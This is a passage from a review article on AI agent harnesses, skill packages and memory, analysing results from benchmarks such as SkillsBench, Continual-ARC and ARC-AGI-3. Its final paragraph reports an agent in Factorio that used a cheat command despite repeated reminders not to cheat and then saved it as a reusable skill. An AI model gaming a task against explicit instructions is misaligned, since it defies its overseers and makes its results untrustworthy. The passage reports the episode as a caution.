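| GLM-4.7 | 72% | 86% | −39% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% | 80% | −30% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60% | 69% | −49% | 71% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 44% | 44% | −42% | 70% |

For the strongest models, the gain is almost entirely a reduction in cost. GPT-5.2's average cost per task fell from $1.77 to $0.43, while its success rate rose by three points. Some of the weaker models also became more capable, and across all eight models the success rate rose from 76% to 82%. Using fewer tokens may explain part of that increase, because each run had limits on time and tokens, and an agent that used fewer tokens was less likely to reach a limit before it finished.

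Most of the token saving came from having code combine the tools, whether or not the agent kept the code afterwards. On 48 of the benchmark's tasks, the researchers let agents write a script for each task, run it and discard it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 1.72 million tokens per task with ordinary tool calls, 0.34 million with saved skills and 0.16 million with disposable scripts. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 1.18 million, 0.26 million and 0.06 million, although its success rate fell from 94% to 85% with the scripts.

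Across the eight models, those whose skills ran more reliably also solved more tasks, with a correlation of 0.65. The researchers conclude that the ability to combine tools is central to success. But eight models is a small sample, and the correlation is about as strong when calculated from the table's success rates *without* skills, which saved skills can't have caused. A simpler explanation is that models that are better at coding do better on both measures.

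An experiment that carried skills from easy tasks to hard ones of the same kind provides better evidence for reuse. Gemini 3 Pro solved 16 of the 21 hard tasks by itself and 19 with skills from the easy tasks, while using 41% fewer tokens. Skills written by one model could also help another. On eight hard tasks, all four models tested succeeded every time with skills written by Claude, and used 54 to 81% fewer tokens. With skills written by MiniMax-M2.1, the change in token use ranged from an 18% decrease to a 48% increase. A skill library can therefore give a weaker model some of a stronger model's ability, and someone looking only at the weaker model's score could mistake this for progress in the model itself.

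When skills could call one another, as they can in Voyager, errors spread between them and GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 90% to 79%. In one failed task, compiling an encyclopedia of dog breeds, a basic skill returned a blank instead of a rare breed's temperament. This crashed the skill that called it, and then the larger skill that built the encyclopedia. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 96% of the tasks with nested skills, but its average token use rose from 0.40 million to 0.63 million.

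### Saved rules that don't reach the agent

Each task in *SkillCraft* repeats the same work, so a new skill is useful almost immediately. In a job that lasts for weeks, an agent may need a skill again only after doing many other things. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) tested this situation in *Continual-ARC* with ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from examples of before-and-after grids and applies it to a new grid.

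Lenton and colleagues gave each agent 200 puzzles based on 25 rules. Every rule came up eight times, often after a long gap and always with a new grid, so an agent couldn't repeat an old answer. For each puzzle, an agent could ask for up to eight worked examples and make up to eight wrong attempts. Each example or wrong attempt carried a one-point penalty, and failing the puzzle carried a 16-point penalty. They then tested the agents on new puzzles with the same rules. They compared each agent's penalties with those of an identical agent whose memory they erased before every puzzle.

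Most of the experiments ran two models in Prime Agent, a harness that keeps notes between sessions. The simple baseline had no coding tools. It kept the worked examples it had already obtained and showed them to the model again when the same rule returned. A third method, the program library, had the model write a program for each rule. If the program reproduced the examples, the library saved it and ran it automatically the next time the rule appeared.

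| Method | Saving with Qwen3.5-9B | Saving with GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Agent as supplied | none measurable | 25% |
| Reusing earlier examples | 37% | 44% |
| Prime Agent with expert instructions | none measurable | 74% |
| Program library | 65% | 81% |

Prime Agent, as supplied, saved less than the simple baseline with both models. GLM-5.3 Flash had written down a rule for every puzzle type, but Prime Agent showed it only six saved entries per session and selected them before the next puzzle was known. The right rule reached the model on only 40 of 154 returns (26%). Voyager, by contrast, searched its library after choosing a task, so it could look for skills suited to that task.

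Lenton and colleagues also ran three harnesses with a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna. As supplied, none of them saved a measurable amount, and none kept the examples it had paid for. In Prime Agent, the model never marked an entry for use in later sessions, so the harness discarded its notes. Hermes Agent loaded its saved skills on every return, but they contained only general advice. OpenClaw never moved anything into its long-term memory.

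The expert instructions told the agents to write a program for each rule, test it against the examples, save it and reuse it. Wang and colleagues built much the same procedure into Voyager. The instructions raised GLM's saving to 74%, and GPT-6 Luna's to between 62 and 72% in all three harnesses. The models could already write the programs and the harnesses could already store them, but the agents rarely did this on their own. The smaller Qwen model benefited only when GLM wrote Qwen's notes and both models had the instructions, in which case it saved 34%.

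Prime Agent was tested as supplied, and its Python skills failed to load, so a working installation might have done better. But the other two harnesses also saved little, and a wider survey of 124 papers found related problems. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) found repeated evidence that checking skills before saving them matters. It also found that searches can get worse as a library grows, and that agents may use skills often without benefiting much from them.

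GLM solved nearly every puzzle even when the researchers erased its memory, so better notes mainly reduced how many examples it requested and how many wrong attempts it made.

### Old skills and new rules

If the recombination claim is right, an agent with a good library should be able to solve new kinds of problems, as well as repeat old tasks with less work. Lenton and colleagues tested this with 100 puzzles whose rules hadn't appeared before. The old and new puzzles use the same set of 160 basic operations, so an agent could in principle have saved useful pieces from the old rules and combined them into new ones. None of the agents that relied on notes or saved programs improved measurably on the new rules, including Qwen when it had a full set of programs and notes written by GLM, which had solved 98% of the earlier puzzles.

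When Lenton and colleagues changed Qwen's weights by training it to imitate GLM's replies, its costs on the new rules fell by 29%, and it solved 47 to 52 of the 100 puzzles, up from 18. This clear increase in capability came from the model, but part of it only made up for difficulty with the harness, since the untrained model solved 31 of the puzzles in a simpler setup without Prime Agent.

The results may differ because of how closely the new tasks resembled the old ones. In Minecraft, a compass and a golden sword need many of the same materials and methods as the items Voyager had already made. The hard tasks in *SkillCraft* require more of the same information as the easy ones. In both cases, a saved program could do part of the new task without changes. A new ARC rule needs a new program, and a program for an old rule helps only if the model can recognise which piece of it to reuse.

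## Skill packages written by people and the problem of choosing among them

Voyager and the agents in *SkillCraft* wrote their own skills. People can also write skills for agents, and those skills can contain expert knowledge that the model lacks. Anthropic introduced a standard format for such skills in October 2025, and other developers' harnesses now support it.

A *skill package* is a folder built around a text file called SKILL.md, which starts with the skill's name and a short description, followed by the instructions. The folder may also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent loads a package in stages. The model first sees only the names and descriptions of the installed skills. If it judges that a skill fits the task, it opens the full instructions, and then the other files as needed. Installing many skills therefore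 takes up little of the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. But if a skill's description is poor, the agent may never read its instructions.

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million skill packages in public collections, without removing duplicates across collections. The main file in a typical package has about 1,200 tokens. Of the packages they could download, 60% contained only that file, so most skills are written advice with no code attached.

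### Success with and without skills

SkillsBench measures how much such packages help. Its 87 tasks span eight fields, and most would take a human specialist more than an hour. The skills must describe how to do a class of tasks without giving the answer to any one of them, and the task instructions never say which skills to use. A program checks the results. Li and colleagues tested 18 pairings of a model and a harness, running each task three times with skills and three times without.

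In one task, the agent has to analyse hedge funds' holdings from their filings with the US securities regulator. None of the 54 runs without skills succeeded, but 37 of 54 did when the agent had a skill explaining where to find the filings, how to read their format and how to compare one quarter with another.

Across all tasks and pairings, skills raised the success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every pairing improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The table shows the pairings with the smallest and largest gains, and the three models that ran in more than one harness.

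| Model | Harness | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 |
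| GLM 5.1 | OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 |

The three models tested in two harnesses all gained more from skills in their own developer's harness, by 4 to 7 points. This difference is an interaction gain between skills and harness. Each figure comes from only 261 runs, so chance could explain any one of these differences, but all three are in the same direction.

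A newer model can benefit more or less from skills than its predecessor. In OpenHands, switching from MiniMax M2.7 to MiniMax M3 added 11.6 points without skills and 18.1 with them. Switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 added 3.6 points without skills and 1.0 with them. A better model may follow a skill's instructions more reliably, but may also already know more of what they contain.

The benefit also depended on the field. Skills added 28.8 points in natural science, 24.1 in media production and 18.9 in cybersecurity, but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics and operations research. Mathematics had about as much room to improve as natural science, since success rates without skills were 45.7% and 42.0%, so that doesn't explain the gap between them. Li and colleagues think that models learn a lot about programming and mathematics in training but less about specialised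 procedures such as processing scientific signals. With only 5 to 16 tasks in each field, a few unusual tasks could change the ranking.

The ten tasks that benefited most also account for nearly half of the overall gain. They improved by an average of 67 points, compared with about 10 for the other 77 tasks.

Skills lowered the success rate on 13 tasks. Li and colleagues found that some skills prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would do, replaced a better approach the agent would have chosen, or sent it to software it couldn't debug. These explanations are plausible, but the largest drop, 7.4 percentage points, amounts to four runs out of 54 and could easily be due to chance.

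Scores rose by 18.0 points on tasks with one skill, 19.0 on tasks with two or three, and 10.1 on tasks with four or more. Li and colleagues conclude that a few focused skills work better than a large bundle, because extra material can distract the agent or give it conflicting advice. But each group contains different tasks, and those that need four or more skills may be harder. Testing this explanation would require varying the number of skills on the same task.

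The average gain on SkillsBench is probably larger than most users would see. The reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they chose skills from the top quarter for quality. These skills average 10.1 on a 12-point scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. The benchmark therefore shows how much good skills can help on tasks that suit them.

### Skills that agents wrote for themselves

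If agents could write skills as good as those written by people, they could improve without human help. Li and colleagues tested this with three of the pairings. In one session, the agent received the task and Anthropic's skill for writing skills, with instructions to write packages without solving the task. In a fresh session, the agent then attempted the task with those packages.

Success fell below the rate without any skills by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI. Skills written by people had raised success for the same three agents by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

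The researchers read twelve transcripts from Codex and Gemini CLI, and in ten of them the agent never opened or mentioned the new packages. In Claude Code, where both sessions shared one run, writing the skill sometimes kept the agent from completing the task. One agent had already exported a 3D model correctly, but only to a temporary folder, because its instructions told it not to solve the task. The run ended while it was still writing the skill.

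Other packages presented mistakes as fact. One stated that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimetres and included a script that converted them. The next session ran the script without checking it and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The human-written skill included a warning against assuming millimetres. Even this example is ambiguous, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading too.

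These findings don't fully explain the losses. A package that an agent never opens should leave its success rate unchanged, so unopened packages can explain why Codex and Gemini CLI didn't improve, but not why they lost 11 points. Writing the packages can't have displaced work on the tasks either, because those agents wrote them in advance. The researchers also picked transcripts with extreme results, which may not be typical.

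Later results suggest that self-written skills are more often useless than harmful. Tao and colleagues ran a similar test with GPT-6 Luna in Codex. Self-written skills lowered the success rate from 45.5% to 42.9%, while a different procedure built on Anthropic's skill for writing skills raised it to 48.0%.

### Skills revised by testing

In the SkillsBench test, the agents never tried out their skills before using them. Skill∞, published in October 2026, adds this step. An improving agent runs a task with the current skill, reads the transcript to find what went wrong, and writes one or two revised versions. For each, it records the effect it expects and the result that would disprove that expectation. It then tests the revisions. A separate reviewer rejects any that make no real change or that the agent never loads, and the improving agent picks a version to continue from. It can try up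 to four revisions for each skill.

One skill was for exporting the parts of a 3D scene as files. In the first practice run, all 60 individual parts passed the tests, but a file that combined several parts failed. The agent improving the skill found that the program had left out some nested parts and ignored the positions of the larger groups. It added a script and a few rules to the package, and the skill then succeeded in all five test runs.

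On 83 SkillsBench tasks, GPT-6 Luna succeeded 45.5% of the time without skills, 56.4% with human-written skills and 60.7% with skills from Skill∞. This is good evidence that models can write useful skills when they can test and revise them. There is weaker evidence that these skills are better than human-written ones, because most of the lead comes from five mathematics tasks, on which Skill∞ scored 92% and the human-written skills 40%. On the other 78 tasks, the lead is only about one point. Human-written skills did better in cybersecurity, natural science and finance.

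The improving agent could read the tests and reference solutions for its practice tasks, and in the 3D example it took the rule for grouping parts from a reference solution. Some of the knowledge in these skills therefore still came indirectly from people.

Skill∞ stores the improving agent's instructions as a skill package too, and Tao and colleagues had the agent revise that package before they used it on the 83 tasks. Without this step, the success rate was 55.9%. The original instructions let the agent keep a revision that scored no better than its predecessor if it addressed a known fault. The revised instructions also required evidence from a run that the fault was shrinking, and the share of tied revisions the agent kept fell from 83% to 54%.

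Tao and colleagues describe this as recursive self-improvement, in which each gain makes the next one easier, but the evidence covers very little recursion. The agent kept two revisions of its instructions. The first raised the instructions' score, which is the average improvement in the skills they produced, from 0.55 to 0.83, and the second left it unchanged.

Testing can help even without reference solutions. In *SKILLAXE* (Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2026), a model compared an agent's work with and without a skill and judged whether the agent had followed each of the skill's rules. If an agent used the wrong shade of yellow when a rule said only "yellow", the system rewrote the rule, but if the rule gave the exact colour code, it attributed the error to the agent. One round of revision raised the success rate of model-written skills on 77 SkillsBench tasks from 32.5% to 41.6%. The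 main change was that agents produced work the checker could grade on 73% of the tasks, up from 49%.

### Choosing from a large library

SkillsBench gives an agent only the few skills that belong to its task. An agent with a large library also has to find the right ones. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) measured how well models find the right skills as the library grows.

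The experiment, published in January 2026, used up to 200 invented skills for tasks such as arithmetic, coding and translation. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini received a request and a list of skill names and descriptions, and had to reply with the identifier of the skill that matched the request. They didn't carry out the task, so the experiment measured only whether they chose the right skill.

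Both models chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Li fitted the results with the curve

accuracy = α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ),

where N is the number of skills and α is the accuracy with a very small library. The number κ is the library size at which accuracy has fallen to half of α, and γ sets how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o, κ was about 84 and γ about 1.6. Li compares the decline to a phase transition, an abrupt change like water freezing. But the fitted curve gives about 67% at 50 skills, 42% at 100 and 20% at 200, which is a large but fairly gradual decline.

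Similar skills caused many of the errors. With 20 clearly different skills, both models chose correctly every time. Li then replaced half of them with look-alikes, such as one that calculates an average next to one that calculates a sum. The library still had 20 skills, but accuracy fell by 18 to 30%. Adding the full instructions for each skill to the list made no clear difference, so the amount of text seems to matter less than how easily the model can tell the skills apart.

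Models chose more accurately in two stages, first picking a group of related skills and then one skill within it. In libraries of 60 to 120 skills, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to about 84%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. Some of the errors in this test would have been harmless, because the groups contained near-synonyms such as "Calculate Sum" and "Compute Total", and only one counted as correct.

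Both models date from 2024, and newer ones probably choose better, but models from late 2025 still had trouble with large libraries in tests with real skills. *Generative Skill Composition for LLM Agents* tested GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro on 75 SkillsBench tasks and varied which skills they received. GPT-5.2-Codex's success rate rose from 22.2% to 29.3% with the whole library of 196 skills in the prompt, and to 51.1% with only the skills that people had picked for each task. The useful skills were present both times, so the difference of nearly 22 points came from leaving out the others. This comparison is better evidence for small sets than SkillsBench's own, because it used the same tasks for both sets.

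### Which skills, how many and in what order

Many tasks need several skills, which makes the choice harder than picking one from a list. Suppose an agent must find which river stations in Michigan flooded during the first week of April 2025. It needs one skill to look up the official flood level for each station, another to download the water measurements, and a third to compare the two. The comparison has to come last because it uses the results of the other two skills.

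A common approach is to score each skill separately for its similarity to the request and load the top three. Three happens to be the right number here, but it would be too many for some tasks and too few for others. Separate scores also don't account for the skills the agent already has. Two skills that download the same data may both score highly, although the second adds nothing once the agent has the first. Whether to include a skill, where to place it in the order, and when to stop adding skills therefore depend on the rest of the set.

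SkillComposer, the system that the paper proposes, makes these decisions together. A small neural network reads the task and the skill descriptions, then picks one skill at a time until it picks a stop symbol. Each choice takes the earlier ones into account. For a plan with skills A, B and C, the probability is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(stop given A, B and C),

with every term also depending on the task. The sequence gives the order, and the position of the stop symbol gives the number. The network also estimates separately how many skills the task needs and how relevant each one is, and the system adds a score for words that the request and a description share. It trained on nearly 10,000 examples, almost all written by Google's Gemini models.

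| Skills given to the agent | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 25.8% |
| Whole library | 29.3% | 38.7% |
| Three most similar | 44.0% | 41.8% |
| SkillComposer's choice | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Picked by people | 51.1% | 48.4% |

Agents using SkillComposer scored 4 to 6 points lower than agents given skills that people had picked. But loading the three skills most similar to the task worked almost as well as SkillComposer. The two methods differed by three runs out of 225 for GPT-5.2-Codex and five for Gemini 3 Pro, which is too small a difference to show that agents succeeded more often when the choice of skills, their number and their order were decided together. Most of the improvement came from not loading the whole library.

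Individual tasks show how the choices depend on one another. To find a planet's orbital period from a star's brightness, SkillComposer chose three skills, and GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded in all three runs. People had picked the same three skills plus two more, one of them redundant. With those five, the agent failed every time because the extra skills led it into a longer and less accurate analysis. On a mathematical proof, SkillComposer stopped after one skill, and the agent failed one run in three. With three skills chosen by similarity, the agent succeeded every time. SkillComposer tended to stop too early on tasks that needed several skills, probably because most of its training examples were short.

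None of these comparisons isolates the effect of order. Li, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale*, came closer by keeping the skills the same and changing how agents used them. The agent either called the skills freely or followed a plan from their system, AgentSkillOS, which divided the task into parts, assigned a skill to each and identified which parts needed the results of others. On 30 tasks such as making slides, videos and web pages, a model judging the results chose those from the planned version more often.

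This suggests that planning can help even when an agent already has the right skills. However, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the plans and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried them out, while the agent without a plan used only Sonnet, so some of the advantage may have come from the stronger model.

AgentSkillOS also performed better with a very large library. With 200,000 skills available, its best version won 70 of 120 comparisons with the other systems, compared with 35 for an agent that had the whole library but no plan and 25 for an agent with no skills. The researchers explain that as a library grows, Claude Code leaves more of it out of the model's view. Adding skills may therefore not give the agent more to use.

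### Separating human knowledge from interaction gain

SkillsBench compares an agent that has all of a task's skills with one that has none. The 16.6-point gain therefore includes both human knowledge that would have helped even if the agent had received only one skill and any interaction gain between skills. Li, Liu and colleagues leave for future work the question of when skills help one another and when they interfere.

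For a task with two skills, A and B, an experimenter could separate these effects with the same four-way comparison used to measure any interaction gain. The table shows two invented tasks.

| | No skills | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task | 10% | 55% | 15% | 60% | 0 points |
| Second task | 10% | 15% | 15% | 60% | 40 points |

SkillsBench would report a gain of 50 points for both tasks. On the first, nearly all of the gain comes from the knowledge in A, and none of it requires having the two skills together. On the second, each skill is nearly useless without the other. Only the second task would support the claim that recombination produces large gains, and even there the skills contain knowledge that people supplied.

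Adding a skill also makes the prompt longer, and the extra length alone could affect the result. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest comparing skills with irrelevant text of the same length. In the four-way comparison, such text could take the place of each missing skill.

The main practical difficulty is chance, because the calculation combines four measured success rates, each with its own error. If each version has n independent runs, the standard error of the interaction gain, a measure of how far chance typically moves the result, can be as large as 1/√n. With 54 runs per version, as SkillsBench has for each task, that is about 14 points, too large for a reliable conclusion about a single task. Averaging over many tasks reduces the error. SkillsBench has 43 tasks with two or three skills (with three, B could stand for two of them together), and 54 runs of each would give 2,322 runs per version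 and a standard error of about 2 points. The benchmark already includes the versions with no skills and with all of them, and the two missing versions would take 4,644 more runs, about half as many as Li, Liu and colleagues have already done.

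## ARC-AGI-3: the same models with different memory and tools

A skill package helps when someone has already worked out how to do that kind of task. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games that the player has never seen, so nobody can write the skill in advance. The leading models scored below 1% on it in spring 2026, and by September one scored 99.9%. Newer models account for part of this rise, and changes to the harness, especially to what it let a model remember, account for much of the rest.

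### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks, introduced the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, but nobody explains what these actions do or how to win. A game has at least six levels, and later levels combine rules the player has to discover in earlier ones.

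The foundation kept only games that at least two people could finish on their first try, though some are still hard. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, all ten players finished the public game r11l, but only two of fourteen finished bp35.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the median person who completed a level used h actions and the model used a, the model's score for that level is

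(h/a)², up to a maximum of 115%.

A level that the model doesn't complete scores zero. The first level has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on. A game's score is the weighted average of its level scores, and it can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

In the spring, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first of seven levels in a game called ka59, using 37 actions, and got no further. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives its score for the game as 2.04%. The levels are weighted from 1 to 7, and the weights add up to 28, so the first level counts for 1/28 of the game and the model's score on that level was about 57%. A level's score is the square of the ratio between the median person's action count and the model's, which implies that the median person needed about 28 actions, since (28/37)²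 is 57%.

Because of the squaring, a model that completes every level with twice as many actions as the median person scores only 25%. A score of 62.7% could mean that a model completed every level with 26% more actions than the median person, or that it was efficient on some levels and failed others. A harness can therefore raise the score a lot just by reducing the number of actions the model takes.

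Anyone can run the 25 public games. Official scores come from 55 semi-private games, and another 55 are reserved for a competition. Scores on the public and semi-private games aren't directly comparable, and it's unclear which set is harder. ARC Prize described the public games as easier in its original paper but describes them as harder in its current testing policy.

### The first scores

When the benchmark launched in March, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50% on the semi-private games. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Recordings of the public games show the models often identified what an action did but not what it was for. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 inferred that clicking teleported its character, and this theory happened to work on the first level. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on targets.

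ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in July and that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% two weeks later. Both used the official harness, which had changed slightly since the launch. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new prompt that explicitly invited models to carry notes forward. Anthropic hasn't explained Opus 5's improvement. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that targeted training data and reinforcement learning may have contributed, in which case part of the gain could come from practice on similar games.

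### How the official harness erased the model's thinking

OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and found that the model spent a long time on each move but made little progress. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this to the harness.

On each turn, the model received the current board, its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them. It reasoned in private, then replied with an action and sometimes another note. The harness carried out the action and kept the reply but deleted the private reasoning, so on the next turn the model could not see the plan or theory behind its last move.

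Suppose the model presses a key and a shape rotates. It reasons that the shape's direction may determine which side gets painted, and plans to test this by painting once, rotating the shape and painting again. Its reply contains only the first step. On the next turn it sees some paint and a list of moves, but not its theory or the rest of its plan. It has to interpret the game again and may settle on a different theory, so it never completes the experiment.

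The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. One board takes 64 × 64 = 4,096 characters, so at most 42 boards fit. The sixth level of the public game vc33 takes about 50 actions, so even a model that played as efficiently as a person would lose the start of the level before finishing it.

OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products. *Retained reasoning* keeps the private reasoning from one turn to the next, and compaction summarises old messages instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It also wrote about a sixth as many tokens, partly because it no longer had to work out the game afresh on every turn. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games. The 38.3% score comes from both changes together, so it doesn't show how much either would achieve alone.

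The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones. Because the scores come from different sets of games, they don't show which model was better.

### Memory compared with reasoning effort

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward whatever notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores on the semi-private games at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it replies.

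| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

In the Standard harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort from "none" to the maximum added 27.5 points to its score. Switching to the Provider Adapter harness, with reasoning effort still at "none", added 61.5. Astra did much better with full memory and no reasoning than with maximum reasoning and only its notes, and it cost less, about $23,000 compared with $26,000.

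With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra should have little private reasoning to retain, so most of the 61.5 points presumably came from how the harness handled the rest of the history. This may also explain why Astra did worse in the Standard harness at low effort than at none. With reasoning switched off, the model has to work things out in its reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it does some of that work in private reasoning, which the harness deletes. ARC Prize didn't test this explanation, and each score comes from a single run.

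Memory and reasoning effort appear to be substitutes, but the 100% limit on scores could explain most of the effect. Adding their separate gains to the original 35.2% would give 124%, but the two together reached 98.6%, about 26 points less. The limit alone forces a shortfall of at least 24 points. On harder games, where memory alone wouldn't bring the model so close to the limit, more reasoning might add much more.

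Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, far above GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Better notes may be one reason, since a model that writes down its theories precisely loses less when the harness deletes its reasoning. Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record positions, rules and the exact order of planned moves. In a game with extending and retracting mechanisms, it listed which ones to change, in what order and to what length.

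### A complete log and the code to search it

A model's notes leave out anything that didn't seem important when it wrote them. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the harness record everything instead. After each action, the harness adds the model's plan, the action, the score and the resulting board to a text file. The file can grow to 320,000 lines, far more than a model can read at once, so the agent searches it with text commands or Python programs.

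Fox and colleagues added this log to an ordinary coding agent and tested it on the public games, with a limit of 500 actions per game. The log raised the average score by 15.7 to 21.0 points across three models. With GPT-5.5, they also compared agents that could keep their own files, including notes and programs, with agents whose files the harness erased after every turn.

| GPT-5.5 on the public games | Without the log | With the log |
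|---|---|---|
| Own files erased every turn | 19.9% | 40.7% |
| Own files kept | 24.0% | 41.2% |

The comparison includes runs with the log, with kept files, with both, and with neither. The log alone added 20.8 points, keeping files alone added 4.1, and the two together added 21.3. The combined gain is 3.6 points less than the sum of the separate gains, a difference small enough to be chance. An agent with a full record hardly needs its own notes, because it can look up what happened.

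The log seems to depend more on tools. An agent that had the log but could only read files scored 23.1%. Text search raised this to 27.2%, Python to 38.3%, and the ability to write and edit files to 41.2%. An agent with all the tools but no log scored 24.0%. We can't tell from these scores whether the log and the tools together add more than the sum of their separate gains, because Fox and colleagues don't report a version with neither. The two separate scores, 23.1 and 24.0, add up to 47.1, which is 5.9 points more than the combined score, so the log and the tools add more together only if an agent with neither would score above 5.9%. It might, since it would still see the current board and its recent conversation.

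The log helped most in games where the current board doesn't show enough of the rules. In m0r0, where the player moves two blocks through a maze at once, GPT-5.5 used the log to write a simulation of the game and then searched for routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log. In games whose boards make most of the rules clear, it did well with or without the log.

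In NetHack, a long dungeon game, the log helped more as the agent accumulated a history to search. GPT-5.6 played the game five times in a row, and the log carried over from one attempt to the next. The log was nearly empty at the start of the first attempt, which went only slightly better with it than without it. After five attempts, the average best score was 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without.

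### Programs written for one game

ARC Prize also ran Astra in the PRO-LONG harness, where it built a set of tools for each game. For tu93, a public game set in a maze with guards, Astra first wrote maze_solver.py to find a path. When it met guards, it added the rules for fighting them in combat_solver.py, and later it modelled the moving ones in patrol_solver.py. Another program, sync_state.py, compared its predictions with what happened on the board, so Astra could discover when its idea of the game was wrong.

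This is a good example of an agent creating and combining its own tools. But Astra had already scored 96.7% to 99.9% on the semi-private games without a code interpreter, so near-perfect scores didn't require such programs. ARC Prize cautions that results in PRO-LONG measure the model and its tools together, and that the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

In a study of other models, the programs also didn't build up into a lasting skill library. Wu, Passenger and Song (2026), in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, ran seven sets of public games with the PRO-LONG loop and tracked every program the agents wrote. There were 630 cases of one program reusing another, but only 33 involved a program from an earlier level. Agents abandoned 74% of their programs when the level changed. Many programs contained fixed details, such as the size of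 the board, so they stopped working on a new board. Agents usually kept the general rules by rewriting them in a new program. In *Continual-ARC*, too, saved programs for old rules didn't help agents solve new ones.

The model also made a large difference in Wu and colleagues' results. Opus 4.7 scored 46.8%, while Opus 5 scored between 96.9% and 99.95% in three sets of runs. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, never exceeded 8.4%. The prompts and some settings varied, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but that variation is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

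### Prime Agent

*Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines more parts in one harness. The model works in a Python environment that stays open throughout a run, so it can store data in variables and return to it later. It can also call a function to start sub-agents, which are copies of the agent. Each has its own conversation and Python environment and can work while the main agent continues. The model can edit its saved skills, memories and instructions as it learns, and the harness keeps earlier versions so that bad changes can be undone.

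Karten and colleagues report that Prime Agent with Opus 5 raised the score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 95.5%. The 30% matches Opus 5's official score on the semi-private games, but outside researchers can run only the public games. Karten and colleagues also ran models in harnesses built by the models' developers, but those runs scored below the published results, so they used the published figures. They caution that this comparison doesn't "isolate a causal harness effect".

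Opus 5 did at least as well in Wu and colleagues' simpler harness as in Prime Agent. The simpler harness had a log and code tools but no sub-agents. Prime Agent's prompt for the games was adapted from PRO-LONG. Sub-agents and editable skills may be useful for other work, but on this benchmark there is no sign that they added anything to memory and code.

Editable skills can also preserve bad behaviour. In Factorio, a game about building factories, an agent running in Prime Agent discovered a command that put resources directly into its machines. It used the command despite regular reminders not to cheat, then saved it as a skill for later use.

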